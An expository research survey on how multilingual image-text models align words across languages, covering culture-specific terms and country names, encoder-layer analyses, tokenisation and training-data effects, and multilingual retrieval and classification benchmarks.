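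Words for things that exist mainly in one culture differ in how well they translate. Many languages have borrowed *paella* from Spanish. Japanese *kiji* has an English equivalent, *green pheasant*, but when written in Latin letters it could also mean a newspaper article or dough, which Japanese writes with different characters. Turkish *yalı* has to be either borrowed or described, for example as a "waterside mansion", which also fits houses in Florida. Images of these three mostly show the thing itself, so they vary much less than images of a country.

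Words for culture-specific ideas have neither a short translation nor a fixed appearance. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of text search across languages, gives the example of Japanese *wabi-sabi*, the beauty of humble, weathered and incomplete things. The survey argues that such terms make it harder to build one embedding space for all languages.

### Causes of weak alignment

The simplest cause is that culture-specific terms have few training examples outside their home language. Contrastive training brings a word and its translation together through similar images, so aligning English *yali* (a Turkish waterside house) with the Turkish word requires enough English captions paired with pictures of these houses. If nearly all the captions are Turkish, the Turkish word can have a good embedding while the English word's embedding still depends mostly on its subword pieces, even if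 the training data contains plenty of English overall.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, measured how unevenly captions cover the world. They took captions containing any of 20 common words, such as *house* and *flag*, from three large English datasets. A language model matched places mentioned in the captions to countries, and a classifier removed images that didn't show the thing named. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pairs, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Spanish captions from one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%. These figures are for common words, but names of South American dishes and buildings probably follow a similar pattern.

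Another cause is that languages often borrow or transliterate a word instead of translating it. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) notes that languages tend to borrow words such as *fjord* and *sabbath* wholesale. When both languages use the same alphabet, this can make alignment look better than it is. English, German and Spanish all write *paella*, so without a prompt template the encoder receives the same string and the cosine similarity is 1, even if no training caption mentioned the dish.

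When languages use different scripts, spelling doesn't help the encoder match their words. It has to learn separately that the Russian and Japanese words for paella, *паэлья* and *パエリア*, go with the same images, and its tokeniser may split both into fragments that mean nothing on their own. Chinese often uses a description, *西班牙海鲜饭* ("Spanish seafood rice"), which contains useful clues but would also fit other dishes. In text search, *Bridging Language Gaps* lists proper nouns among the terms that hurt retrieval because they are missing from a system's vocabulary, and short queries offer little context to make up for it.

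Borrowed words can also change meaning. Spanish *salsa* means any sauce, while English *salsa* is usually a spicy tomato dip. The two should match different pictures, but an encoder that receives only the word gets the same input in both languages.

Country names suffer most from a third problem, the lack of a single visible referent. Suppose that training moves a word's embedding to the average of the images that accompany it, and that these images fall into three unrelated groups. In English captions, *Germany* goes with flags and maps 40% of the time, with landmarks 40% and with everyday scenes 20%. For *Deutschland* in German captions, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. The cosine between the two averages is then

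$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.7^2}} \approx 0.59$$

The two names mean the same thing, and the model has learned both correctly from its captions. By contrast, if 95% of the images for *paella* in English and 90% in Spanish show the dish, and the rest all show one unrelated thing, the cosine is above 0.99. These invented shares illustrate why a country name is more sensitive than a dish to what people happen to photograph and describe.

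English country names seem to make CLIP and two other models favour images of people in traditional clothing. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate 2,060 images of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee or working on a laptop. People wore traditional clothing in 28% of the images overall and in 70% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. Alsudais then used CLIP and the two other models to score how well the images matched various prompts. Images with traditional clothing scored higher than the others when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the name was removed. Alsudais tested only English prompts, so it is unknown whether the same countries' names in other languages have this effect.

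Finally, the same kind of thing can look different in the images paired with captions in different languages. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) compares Flickr search results for the same queries in Hindi and English and notes that an Indian wedding looks very different from an American one. The captions that Basu and colleagues studied would have a similar effect, since the houses in Spanish captions are much more often South American than those in English ones.

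In *Cultural and Geographical Influences on Image Translatability of Words across Languages*, Khani, Rasooli and colleagues measured how well images for a word match images for its translation, using thousands of words in 20 languages. They compared up to 100 images per word, all from web pages in the word's language, using an image-recognition network that receives no text. Two words counted as a good match if the images for each word were similar to one another and the two sets overlapped. 50% of concrete Afrikaans words matched their Dutch translations, but only 31% matched their Swahili ones. Images for Afrikaans *park* showed Western-style parks, as in Dutch, while those for Swahili *hifadhi* showed wildlife reserves.

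The exact percentages are unreliable because the translations came from Google Translate and the overlap threshold for each language pair was based on only ten random word pairs. Concrete Urdu words matched Hindi ones 15% of the time and Arabic ones 45% of the time. Khani and colleagues attribute this to religion, but Urdu and Hindi share much of their everyday vocabulary, so problems with the data seem at least as likely to be the cause.

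More training data would not fix all of these problems. More English captions would help with *yali*, and more Russian captions would help with *паэлья*. But if German and English captions pair a country's name with different kinds of images, adding more such captions will only teach the model that difference more precisely.

### Word meaning in text

Studies of text embeddings can show how much word meanings differ between languages in text alone. Their models have no image encoder, so the results don't show where a CLIP-style model would place the same words.

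The comparison of *beautiful* and *beau* comes from Thompson and colleagues' study of 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, which used embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia. A word's alignment score is the correlation between its similarities to its closest neighbours in one language and the corresponding similarities in the other. Two collections of English text had an average alignment of only 0.53, so a score well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that two words differ in meaning.

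Numbers, units of time and close relatives aligned best, at 0.49 to 0.84. *Food* scored 0.42, *dog* 0.37, *water* 0.28, and *feather* and *branch* 0.12. Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers and family terms align well because a few dimensions, such as gender and generation, organise them in a similar way everywhere. Dishes and festivals aren't organised by a few shared dimensions in this way.

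Words also aligned better between languages whose societies share more of 92 non-linguistic cultural traits, even after the researchers accounted for geography and the languages' shared history. The alignment measure agreed only moderately with people's judgements, with a correlation of 0.33 for ratings of 201 Dutch-English pairs and 0.60 for averages over whole categories.

The researchers also used data on how people name pictures. Everyone who named a clothes hanger in Spanish called it *percha*, and 77% of English speakers said *hanger*, but only 33% of Italian speakers gave the most common Italian answer, *appendino*. If Italian captions are as varied, each Italian word for a hanger will appear with fewer images.

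*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) compared the distances between words in 35 languages, using a method similar to RSA. One set of embeddings came from Wikipedia, and another from 38,500 English essays by learners with different native languages. Because the essays were all in English, their words didn't need to be translated.

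They sorted the words into ten groups from most abstract to most concrete. Distances between words were more similar across languages in the more concrete groups, and the correlation between concreteness and similarity was 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays. This fits their expectation that topics such as food and the body translate more faithfully than *injustice* and *democracy*. Distances within a topic were also more similar across languages than distances between topics. For example, food words in another language might be arranged much as they are in English, while the whole group is closer to family or religion.

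Thompson and colleagues found no effect of concreteness. Lewis and colleagues attribute their different result to their larger, random sample of 10,000 words and to their use of all distances, whereas Thompson and colleagues used only the 100 nearest neighbours. Peng and Søgaard found the opposite in language models, with abstract concepts better aligned than physical ones. Because these results conflict, we can't assume that *paella* is easy to align just because it is a concrete noun.

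Neither study included many words like *yalı*. Thompson and colleagues deliberately chose words that are easy to translate, and for the Wikipedia comparison Lewis and colleagues kept only words that had translations in at least 30 of the 35 languages. Their results show that even ordinary words differ between languages, but they don't measure how much worse culture-specific terms align.

In *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, Libovický (2023) tested the names of 40 European countries in 13 languages with four sentence-embedding models. Libovický put each country name into several English sentences meaning "They come from [country]" and machine-translated them. Libovický then averaged the embeddings for each country and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most.

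This direction separated Eastern from Western Europe in all 13 languages in three of the models, and in 11 languages in the fourth. It also correlated with the countries' GDP, with average correlations from 0.47 to 0.79 depending on the model. The models therefore arrange European countries in much the same way across languages. But Libovický examined each language separately, so the result would be the same even if all the German names were far from their English translations.

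The choice of countries matters when comparing mean vectors of country names, because a list of mostly Western European countries would have a different mean from one of mostly Eastern European countries. A CLIP-style model might arrange countries by something more visible than wealth, such as climate or architecture, but we can't tell from Libovický's models whether it does.

### Models that connect text with images

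Multilingual CLIP-style models can work almost equally well across major languages when the images show ordinary scenes. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, tested this with CLIPScore, which rates a caption by its cosine similarity to the image. After fine-tuning, their best model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84 in English and 0.83 to 0.84 in nine other languages, including Korean and Chinese. The captions were translations, each picked by a quality-control program as the best of 25 candidates.

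They also tried a few culture-specific examples: *codfish* for Portugal, *paella* for Spain, *beer* for Germany, *croissant* for France, *ushanka* (a fur hat) for Russia and *cheongsam* (a dress) for China. For each image, the model scored a caption that named the item higher than a more generic one.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test covers only six concepts, most of them internationally famous. A model could also rank *paella* above a general description of food with only a rough representation of the dish. Choosing between *paella* and *risotto*, or between *yalı* and the Turkish word for an ordinary villa, would be harder. The test also doesn't show whether the same word works equally well in other languages.

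In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) used six text-to-image models to generate pictures of 200 concepts, such as *food*, *wedding* and *king*, for ten languages. Some prompts put the concept in the target language after the English words "a photo of". Other prompts were entirely in English but named a nationality, as in "a photo of Russian food". To find which nationality best matched each image, the researchers used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to compare the image with phrases such as "a photo with spanish style".

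OpenCLIP picked the right culture for Stable Diffusion 2.1's images in all ten languages with both kinds of prompt. For AltDiffusion's images, it was right for eight languages with one kind and five with the other. When the concept was in the target language, all the wrong picks for AltDiffusion were American or German. AltDiffusion's text encoder was explicitly trained to give translations similar representations, while Stable Diffusion's was not and simply had other languages in its training data. Ventura and colleagues conclude that explicit alignment removes some of the cultural information.

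That explanation fits the conflict between language neutrality and cultural awareness, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The two generators differ in more than their text encoders, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 has an advantage because its text encoder is an OpenCLIP model, similar to the model used to judge the images. Still, the automatic judgements matched those of human annotators in 75% of cases, which suggests that the differences are at least partly real.

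In a further experiment, adding a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to the English prompt "a photo of a king" gave the king features of that culture. A model can therefore produce a "Russian" picture by recognising the script, without knowing anything specific about the Russian word. In an embedding, part of this effect might appear as a shift shared by all text in that language, which subtracting the language centroid would remove.

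### A test for national names

No published study appears to have directly compared lists of country names across languages in a multilingual CLIP-style model. The closest study, by de Curtò and colleagues, used 11 nouns from street scenes.

A test could combine Libovický's 40 countries with equally long lists of nationalities, personal names and culture-specific things. The control would be 40 ordinary nouns with the same mix of word frequency, token count and spelling overlap. The researcher could subtract the language centroids and then use nearest-neighbour accuracy to check, for example, whether *Deutschland* is closer to *Germany* than to *Austria*.

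A second control list could contain ordinary nouns without a typical picture, such as *holiday*, *sport* and *school*. If these align as poorly as country names, the cause is probably the variety of images rather than nationality. If only the country names align poorly, something about those names needs explaining. Comparing countries whose names differ greatly between languages, such as Germany, with countries whose names barely change, such as Portugal, would show how much alignment depends on spelling. The researcher could also test invented country names spelled identically in every language. If these align as well as *Portugal*, the high score for *Portugal* is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

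With 40 words per list, the difference between 90% and 70% accuracy is only eight words, so the test would have to cover many languages. It should also include images of each country, such as flags, maps, landmarks and street scenes, to check whether the model ranks them in the same order when given the country's name in different languages. This would show whether the model ranks castles higher for *Germany* and offices and supermarkets higher for *Deutschland*.

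### When different embeddings are correct

Some of these differences may be correct. As with *home*, speakers of different languages may picture different things when they use their words for *breakfast* or *wedding*, and if they do, the embeddings should differ too.

This argument works best for ordinary words. It is much weaker for the terms that seem most tied to a culture, because these usually refer to the same thing in every language. A Bosphorus mansion looks the same whether the caption is Turkish or English, and *Germany* and *Deutschland* are one country. People may still want different pictures of Germany, such as a map with German labels or a castle to visit, because they are searching for different purposes. Users who want pictures of an Indian wedding can add the country to their query, but this works only if the model handles the country's name well in their language.

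Other apparent cultural differences are translation problems. Swahili uses *hifadhi* in the names of national parks, so a model that associates it with wildlife is right, and the mistake is pairing it with a word for a city park. In a similar example from Khani and colleagues, images for the Afrikaans and Swahili words for *dance* form separate groups, but Swahili *kucheza* also means "to play".

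One way to tell useful differences from errors is to ask speakers of both languages to choose the images that best fit each word. If the Swahili word for *breakfast* is closer than the English word to the images that Swahili speakers choose, the difference between the two embeddings is useful. If it is further than the English word from both groups' choices, poor training is a more likely explanation. The test would also catch words that are well aligned but wrong in both languages. For example, the embeddings of *Saudi Arabia* and its Arabic name could match perfectly and still misrepresent what people there wear to run, if both are closest to pictures of people jogging in traditional robes.

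## Where in the text encoder the languages drift apart

Asking speakers which images fit a word can show that its embedding is wrong, but not where the mistake arose. Han and colleagues read out the vectors after each stage of the text encoders in Meta CLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 to find out why retrieval is so much worse in some languages. Within each model, Swahili and English captions for the same photograph pass through the same encoder, so researchers can compare their vectors at each stage.

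The retrieval test uses 1,000 XM3600 photographs with captions in six high-resource languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean) and five low-resource ones (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu). For each image, the model searches the 1,000 captions in one language for the matching one. Meta CLIP 2 averages a Recall@1 of 78.1% for the high-resource languages and 44.1% for the low-resource ones. SigLIP 2 averages 63.3% and 21.7%.

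### A caption's path through the encoder

The tokeniser splits the caption into tokens and adds an end-of-sequence marker. Each token has a vector, called its hidden state, which the encoder updates in a series of blocks (24 in Meta CLIP 2 and 27 in SigLIP 2). Within a block of Meta CLIP 2, a token's state can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the end-of-sequence state can draw on the whole caption. After the last block, the model converts this state into the caption's embedding and discards the others. In SigLIP 2, a token's state can take in information from both earlier and later tokens, but the embedding still comes from the last position alone.

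Write $h_\ell(x^L)$ for the end-of-sequence state after block $\ell$ when the caption is in language $L$. Its distance from the state of the English caption for the same photo, averaged over all photos, is

$$d_\ell(L) = \text{average of } \left[1 - \cos\left(h_\ell(x^L),\, h_\ell(x^{\text{en}})\right)\right]$$

Low-resource languages are further from English than high-resource ones after the first block and at every later one. At the last block, the average distance is 0.52 for low-resource languages and 0.40 for high-resource ones in Meta CLIP 2, and 0.70 and 0.56 in SigLIP 2. CKA, which compares the relationships between captions rather than their positions, even shows the languages becoming more alike with depth, but the low-resource ones remain less similar to English than the high-resource ones.

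### Erasing the language from an embedding

An embedding clearly encodes the caption's language. Han and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries between groups of vectors, on captions translated into 13 languages. On XM3600 captions, it identified the right language 99.8% of the time for Meta CLIP 2 and 99.7% for SigLIP 2, compared with 7.7% for guessing. In Meta CLIP 2, classifiers trained on the hidden states were already 96 to 99% accurate after the first block.

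*CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports a different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where language-specific information is concentrated in the second half of the layers. This is presumably because Llama has to produce words in a particular language at the end, which a CLIP-style text encoder does not do.

If the language signal takes up space in the embedding that could otherwise encode the caption's content, removing it should improve retrieval. Han and colleagues removed it in two ways. LEACE makes the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from identifying the language better than by guessing. In effect, it gives every language the same average embedding, much like subtracting language centroids. INLP trains a classifier to identify the language, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats the process on what is left.

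Deleting directions could also damage the content, which might hide a benefit. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. For LEACE this meant 12, because the averages of 13 languages can differ from one another in at most 12 directions. The table shows average Recall@1 in percent.

| Embeddings | Meta CLIP 2, high-resource | Meta CLIP 2, low-resource | SigLIP 2, high-resource | SigLIP 2, low-resource |
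|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| After LEACE | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 random directions deleted | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

LEACE lowered the classifier's accuracy to 3–5%, but retrieval hardly changed. Even after INLP had deleted 128 directions and the classifier's accuracy was only 37–50%, Recall@1 in the low-resource languages stayed within 1.5 points of the original.

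This result follows in part from the test's design, because all 1,000 candidate captions are in the same language. Removing their shared shift $m$ lowers each caption's similarity to an image $x$ by the same amount, $x \cdot m$, so their order stays the same apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors. The experiment shows that the erased directions contain little that retrieval needs, but it doesn't show that the language signal is harmless in a pool of mixed languages.

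The language signal may also remain in a form that linear methods can't remove. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to erase it, but a new classifier could still identify the language in 65 to 98% of cases, and retrieval fell by 2 to 27 points. They could not tell whether losing language information or general damage to the embeddings caused the drop.

### Swapping in the English state

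The next experiment uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state while it processes a caption. Han and colleagues ran an English caption through Meta CLIP 2 and saved its end-of-sequence state three blocks before the end. They ran the Swahili caption for the same photo to the same point, replaced its end-of-sequence state with the English one, and left the states of all the Swahili words unchanged. The last three blocks then produced an embedding as usual.

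Recall@1 for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, and the average for the five low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 73.4%. In SigLIP 2, the same average rose from 21.7% to 66.6%.

These gains look spectacular, but English captions score 69.4% themselves, and the swap supplies most of what the English caption says. After the very last block, it would simply be an English search under another name. The controls help to narrow down what happens at the earlier point:

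- **Random numbers.** Replacing the state with a random vector of the same length reduced the low-resource average in Meta CLIP 2 to 1.6%. The gain therefore doesn't come from merely disturbing the Swahili state.
- **The wrong English caption.** The state of an English caption for a different photo reduced the average to 7.7% in Meta CLIP 2 and 5.2% in SigLIP 2. This rules out the idea that the last blocks only need a state that looks English.
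- **A word in the middle.** Swapping the state of a token in the middle of the caption had no effect after the last block, where the model discards it. Three blocks earlier, it raised the average in Meta CLIP 2 from 44.1% to 49.6%. Most of the useful content has reached the end-of-sequence state by then, but not all of it.
- **Other source languages.** A French state raised Swahili to 78.7%, and the average of the states from all six high-resource languages raised it to 88.0%. English is therefore not a special meeting point for the other languages.

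The last three blocks can evidently produce a good embedding from a good state, even with Swahili words around it. The fault must therefore lie mainly in the tokeniser or the first 21 blocks. Swapping much earlier doesn't narrow this down further, so the results don't identify a single faulty block. In Meta CLIP 2, a swap after the fifth block raised the low-resource average only from 44.1% to 45.5%, because the 19 remaining blocks then drew on the Swahili words.

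### One caption averaged over six languages

Averaging the finished embeddings is simpler and also helps. Han and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each photo's captions in the six high-resource languages and rescaled the result to length 1. Recall@1 in Meta CLIP 2 rose to 95.5%, from an average of 78.1% for the languages individually. German, the best single language, reached 86.5%.

To see why this can help, write the embedding of the caption for photo $i$ in language $L$ as

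$$v_{iL} = c_i + m_L + r_{iL}$$

where $c_i$ is the content that the captions for the photo share, $m_L$ is the shift of the language as a whole, and $r_{iL}$ is whatever is peculiar to this caption in this language. Averaging over six languages keeps $c_i$. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other, the squared length of their average is only a sixth of what it was. The average shift is the same for every photo, so it doesn't help to tell the captions apart.

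The mean vector of a word list averages over the words $i$ instead of over languages. It keeps the language's shift and whatever the words have in common, such as being animals, but loses most of what distinguishes *dog* from *horse*. Searching with it can therefore at best return photos from the right category, whereas searching with a mean across languages can return the right photo.

The gain from averaging must come mostly from the peculiar parts $r_{iL}$, because erasing the language shifts didn't bring a similar gain. Some of these parts are encoder errors, but others are real information. The native captions in XM3600 mention different details, so six people's descriptions together contain more details than one.

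Much of the 17-point gain on XM3600 probably comes from having six different descriptions, judging by results on Flickr30k-200, whose captions are translations. Averaging the six languages there raised Meta CLIP 2's Recall@1 from 78.3% to only 83.9%, less than the 86.3% for English alone. Averaging the five low-resource languages raised it from an average of 60.4% to 76.9%, barely above the 75.7% for Hindi alone. On translated captions, averaging mainly lifts the weak languages to about the level of the strongest.

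Han and colleagues also point out that the average caption is closer to its image. On XM3600, the cosine similarity rose from 0.246 for single captions to 0.309 for the average over the six languages. This increase comes from rescaling the average vector, which has a length of only about 0.796 beforehand ($0.246 / 0.796 \approx 0.309$). Rescaling also stretches the averages of wrong captions, so the higher cosine does not by itself improve retrieval.

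### Retraining the first blocks

Swapping and averaging need captions in other languages, so they can't help someone who has only a Swahili caption. Han and colleagues therefore retrained the first four blocks of Meta CLIP 2 and the first three of SigLIP 2, and left the later blocks and the image encoder unchanged.

They used a million English captions, which the language model GLM-5.1 translated into the other ten languages, and no images. The target $a$ for each caption was the average of the original model's embeddings over all 11 languages. If $z$ is the new embedding of the caption in one language, the training loss is

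$$L_{\text{retrain}} = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,(1 - z \cdot a)$$

The contrastive part works as in CLIP, but pairs each caption with its target instead of an image. The other part pulls the caption directly towards its target, with $\lambda$ setting the strength. Each model took about five hours to train on one GPU. The table shows Recall@1 in percent on the 1,000 XM3600 photographs.

| Language | Meta CLIP 2, before | Meta CLIP 2, after | SigLIP 2, before | SigLIP 2, after |
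|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.1 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 35.7 |
| Filipino | 39.9 | 52.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 31.9 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 52.9 | 33.6 | 38.5 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 69.0 | 30.2 | 42.7 |
| High-resource average | 78.1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 68.6 |

These figures are for finding a caption from an image. When finding an image from a caption, the average for low-resource languages also rose, by 9.7 points in Meta CLIP 2 and 21.2 in SigLIP 2. The method also worked on three other multilingual models, AltCLIP, NLLB-CLIP and mSigLIP, raising their low-resource averages by between 10 and 37 points.

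In a smaller test with 200 photographs, training on the high-resource languages alone lowered SigLIP 2's Recall@1 for the low-resource languages from 38% to 16%. Improving performance in high-resource languages doesn't improve it in low-resource ones, so the first blocks need training on text in each language.

The results fit the idea that the later blocks process unfamiliar states from the earlier ones poorly. When Han and colleagues added small random changes to the state after the first four blocks of Meta CLIP 2, the final embedding moved almost twice as much for Swahili as for English. After retraining, the difference was small. But the gains don't prove that those four blocks cause the problem, since changing them affects everything that follows. In Meta CLIP 2, retraining anywhere between two and eight blocks gave similar results. Retraining the same number of late blocks would be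 a useful comparison.

Retraining also brought the low-resource captions almost as close to English as the high-resource ones. After the last block of Meta CLIP 2, the difference in distance shrank from 0.119 to 0.022. Yet the gap in Recall@1 fell only from 34 to 26 points. Close texts can still match different images, and some of the native captions may be less specific. On the translated captions of Flickr30k-200, the gap fell from 18 to 10 points.

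### The same word in different parts of an image

The street-scene experiment by de Curtò and colleagues shows how poor alignment of a noun affects which regions of an image a model matches to it. They tested two OpenCLIP models in 13 languages. They split each image into small patches, measured each patch's similarity to the noun, and joined neighbouring high-scoring patches into regions. The overlap score for two languages is the area their regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means identical regions.

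In the larger model, non-English queries matched their best region in an image almost as strongly as English queries did, but the overlap between those regions and the English ones averaged only 0.61 for high-resource languages and 0.46 for low-resource ones (Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish). A program that accepts every match above a certain similarity would miss this discrepancy. De Curtò and colleagues suggest querying in two languages and rejecting the result if the regions differ.

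The gap in overlap between high- and low-resource languages widened from 0.114 in the smaller model to 0.143 in the larger one, whose image encoder has seven times as many parameters. Overlap fell most for Luxembourgish (by 0.076) and Basque (by 0.056), which outweighed Arabic's gain of 0.033. For example, overlap fell from 0.26 to 0.16 for the Luxembourgish term for a traffic sign and rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for the Arabic term for a traffic light.

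De Curtò and colleagues conclude that the low-resource languages select the wrong region. But their measure compares each language with English, not with the object's true position, so the English region could be the wrong one in some images. They also treat the 2,310 combinations of noun and image in each language as separate observations, which produces p-values below $10^{-300}$. With only 11 nouns, one unusual translation affects 210 of those observations, so the evidence is much weaker than p-values that small would normally indicate.

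### Too many tokens or too little data?

Tokenisation happens before the first block, so it is an obvious possible cause of a difference that already exists there. If the tokeniser splits a Telugu word into many fragments, the early blocks have to combine them before they can relate the word to the rest of the caption. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025), which compared tokenisers on more than 200 languages, calls tokenisation a key driver of unequal performance in language models.

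Han and colleagues counted tokens in translations of the same sentences. The low-resource languages needed 1.19 to 1.44 times as many tokens as English in Meta CLIP 2, and 1.59 to 2.83 times as many in SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 also performs worse in these languages. The length limit does not explain this, because at most 0.3% of the captions in any language exceeded it.

German doesn't fit this explanation well. It needs only 1.31 times as many tokens as English in SigLIP 2, fewer than any of the low-resource languages, but its Recall@1 is 33.7%. Retraining the first blocks with the same tokeniser raised that to 43.8%. In mSigLIP, German reaches 86.3%, so the problem must be specific to SigLIP 2, but Han and colleagues don't explain it.

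*CLIPPO* (2022) describes a model that has no tokeniser and processes text as images of the written words. Its scores across the XM3600 languages still correlate strongly with those of tokeniser-based models trained on the same data, with the biggest differences in Japanese and Korean. If token splitting were the main reason some languages score badly, removing the tokeniser should have changed the pattern more.

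The other main possible cause is a lack of training data. Across ten languages, Han and colleagues compared each language's share of WebLI-100B with its distance from English after the first few blocks. Languages with less data were further from English, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in Meta CLIP 2 and −0.64 in SigLIP 2. But WebLI-100B is only a proxy for these models' training data, and languages with less data also often have poorer captions and more token splitting.

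*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it changed the data and kept the tokeniser the same. It compared models trained on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from WebLI-100B with models trained on the full collection. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the smaller samples were repeated. With more distinct pairs, Recall@1 for finding Telugu captions rose from 3.9% to 23.3% and then to 30.3%. Recall@1 for English captions rose much less, from 58.4% to 61.6% and then to 64.2%.

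They also repeated pairs from seven low-resource languages more often, raising each language's share to 1%. With the full collection, Recall@1 for Swahili captions rose from 20.5% to 34.2% and for Filipino from 28.6% to 39.8%. Telugu gained only about 3 points and Bengali 2, while Hindi stayed at 36.5%. The average for high-resource languages barely changed.

The size of the increase in data might explain the result for Hindi, whose share rose less than fourfold, but not for Telugu, whose share rose more than Swahili's. Swahili and Filipino use the Latin alphabet, while Telugu, Bengali and Hindi use other scripts. Perhaps extra training data helps more when the encoder can reuse word fragments from languages it has seen more often, in which case the effect of data volume would depend partly on tokenisation. This is only a guess, because there are so few languages to compare.

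Han and colleagues examined finished models, so they can't say when during training the languages separate or why. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model several times, changing only the tokeniser, the amount of text or its quality, and track the hidden states during training.

These experiments use everyday captions and nouns such as *car* and *road*, so none of them isolates culture-specific terms. The closest to a cultural test is CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images from different cultures, which Han and colleagues used to test the retrained models. The low-resource languages gained 1.8 points in Meta CLIP 2 and nothing in SigLIP 2, compared with average gains of 7.8 and 14.9 points on four other tests. CVQA results are noisy, but they suggest that pulling captions towards their translations may add little cultural knowledge.

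For a word like *yalı*, which the model probably knows better in Turkish, it would make sense to reverse the swap and put the state of a Turkish caption into an English one. If the English caption then found the right mansion, that would show that the image encoder can recognise such houses and that the problem was in the English text. If neither caption found it, better alignment between the two languages would not help.

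## What misalignment costs in search and classification

Misalignment reduces accuracy more when a task requires finer distinctions. A model that represents Thai poorly may still distinguish a train from a wedding but fail to choose correctly among 1,000 categories or between two nearly identical photographs.

### Naming objects in 100 languages

*Babel-ImageNet* tests zero-shot classification with ImageNet's labels in 100 languages besides English. It avoids machine translation by taking the labels from BabelNet, a multilingual network that merges WordNets, Wikipedia and other sources. Each ImageNet category has a WordNet number, and BabelNet links words in hundreds of languages to the same numbers. For each category, the researchers discarded any words that BabelNet had obtained by machine translation and took the first one left. They also discarded words spelled exactly like an English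 label, because a model could recognise those from its English training. Checks in seven languages found errors in 5.4% of the labels on average.

The researchers used NLLB to translate CLIP's 80 English templates, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and averaged the resulting embeddings for each label. For Arabic, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, they compared the results with those from existing translations of ImageNet, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both.

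Not every category has a word in every language. German has 738 labels, Swahili 220 and Xhosa 35, and this count serves as the benchmark's rough guide to a language's resources. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for four models, as of 2024. NLLB-SigLIP combines SigLIP's image encoder with NLLB's text encoder.

| Model | English | High-resource (16 languages) | Medium (35) | Low (32) | Very low (17) |
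|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, large | 77.0 | 52.2 | 41.0 | 23.6 | 13.8 |
| mSigLIP | 75.1 | 56.7 | 48.2 | 29.1 | 17.3 |
| M-CLIP, L/14 | 52.3 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 29.7 | 19.8 |
| NLLB-SigLIP, large | 52.0 | 39.8 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 40.6 |

These figures understate the gaps, because choosing among 200 categories is easier than choosing among 1,000. When the researchers tested each language on 100 random categories, or on all its categories if it had fewer, mSigLIP scored 94% in English, 76% in high-resource languages and 32% in low-resource ones.

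In Punjabi, mSigLIP classified 3% of the images correctly. The smaller version of NLLB-SigLIP, whose image encoder is the same size, classified 60% correctly, so the images contain enough information and mSigLIP must be failing on the Punjabi text. But NLLB-SigLIP's even performance across languages comes with much lower accuracy in English.

Label accuracy predicts search performance fairly well. Across models and languages, it has a correlation of 0.75 with Recall@1 for finding XM3600 images from captions. But a model can handle a language's nouns well and still do badly on its sentences. mSigLIP scores 67% on German labels and 63% on Japanese ones, with almost the same number of labels in each language. On xFlickrCo, a test of caption search in eight languages, it finds the right image for 59% of German captions but only 29% of Japanese ones. Similarly, mSigLIP and the large OpenCLIP model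 score 41% and 40% on Thai labels, but their Recall@1 on XM3600's Thai captions is 25% and 54%. Japanese and Thai are both written without spaces between words, which may help explain mSigLIP's weaker search results, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

The categories come from an English dictionary and lean towards things familiar in English-speaking countries. A good score in Turkish is therefore weak evidence that the model can recognize a *yalı*, a waterside mansion on the Bosphorus.

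### One changed object

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) provides a finer test, using 953 pairs of images that differ in one detail. In one pair, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in the original image and a giraffe in the edited copy, and the captions differ only in the name of the animal. Each pair has captions in 14 languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the English captions.

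A model passes on a pair only if it makes four correct choices: the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. If $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the similarities of the matching pairs, this means

$$\min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21})$$

To pass, a model must give the two matching pairs the two highest of the four similarities, so a model that produced random similarities would pass one time in six, or about 17%.

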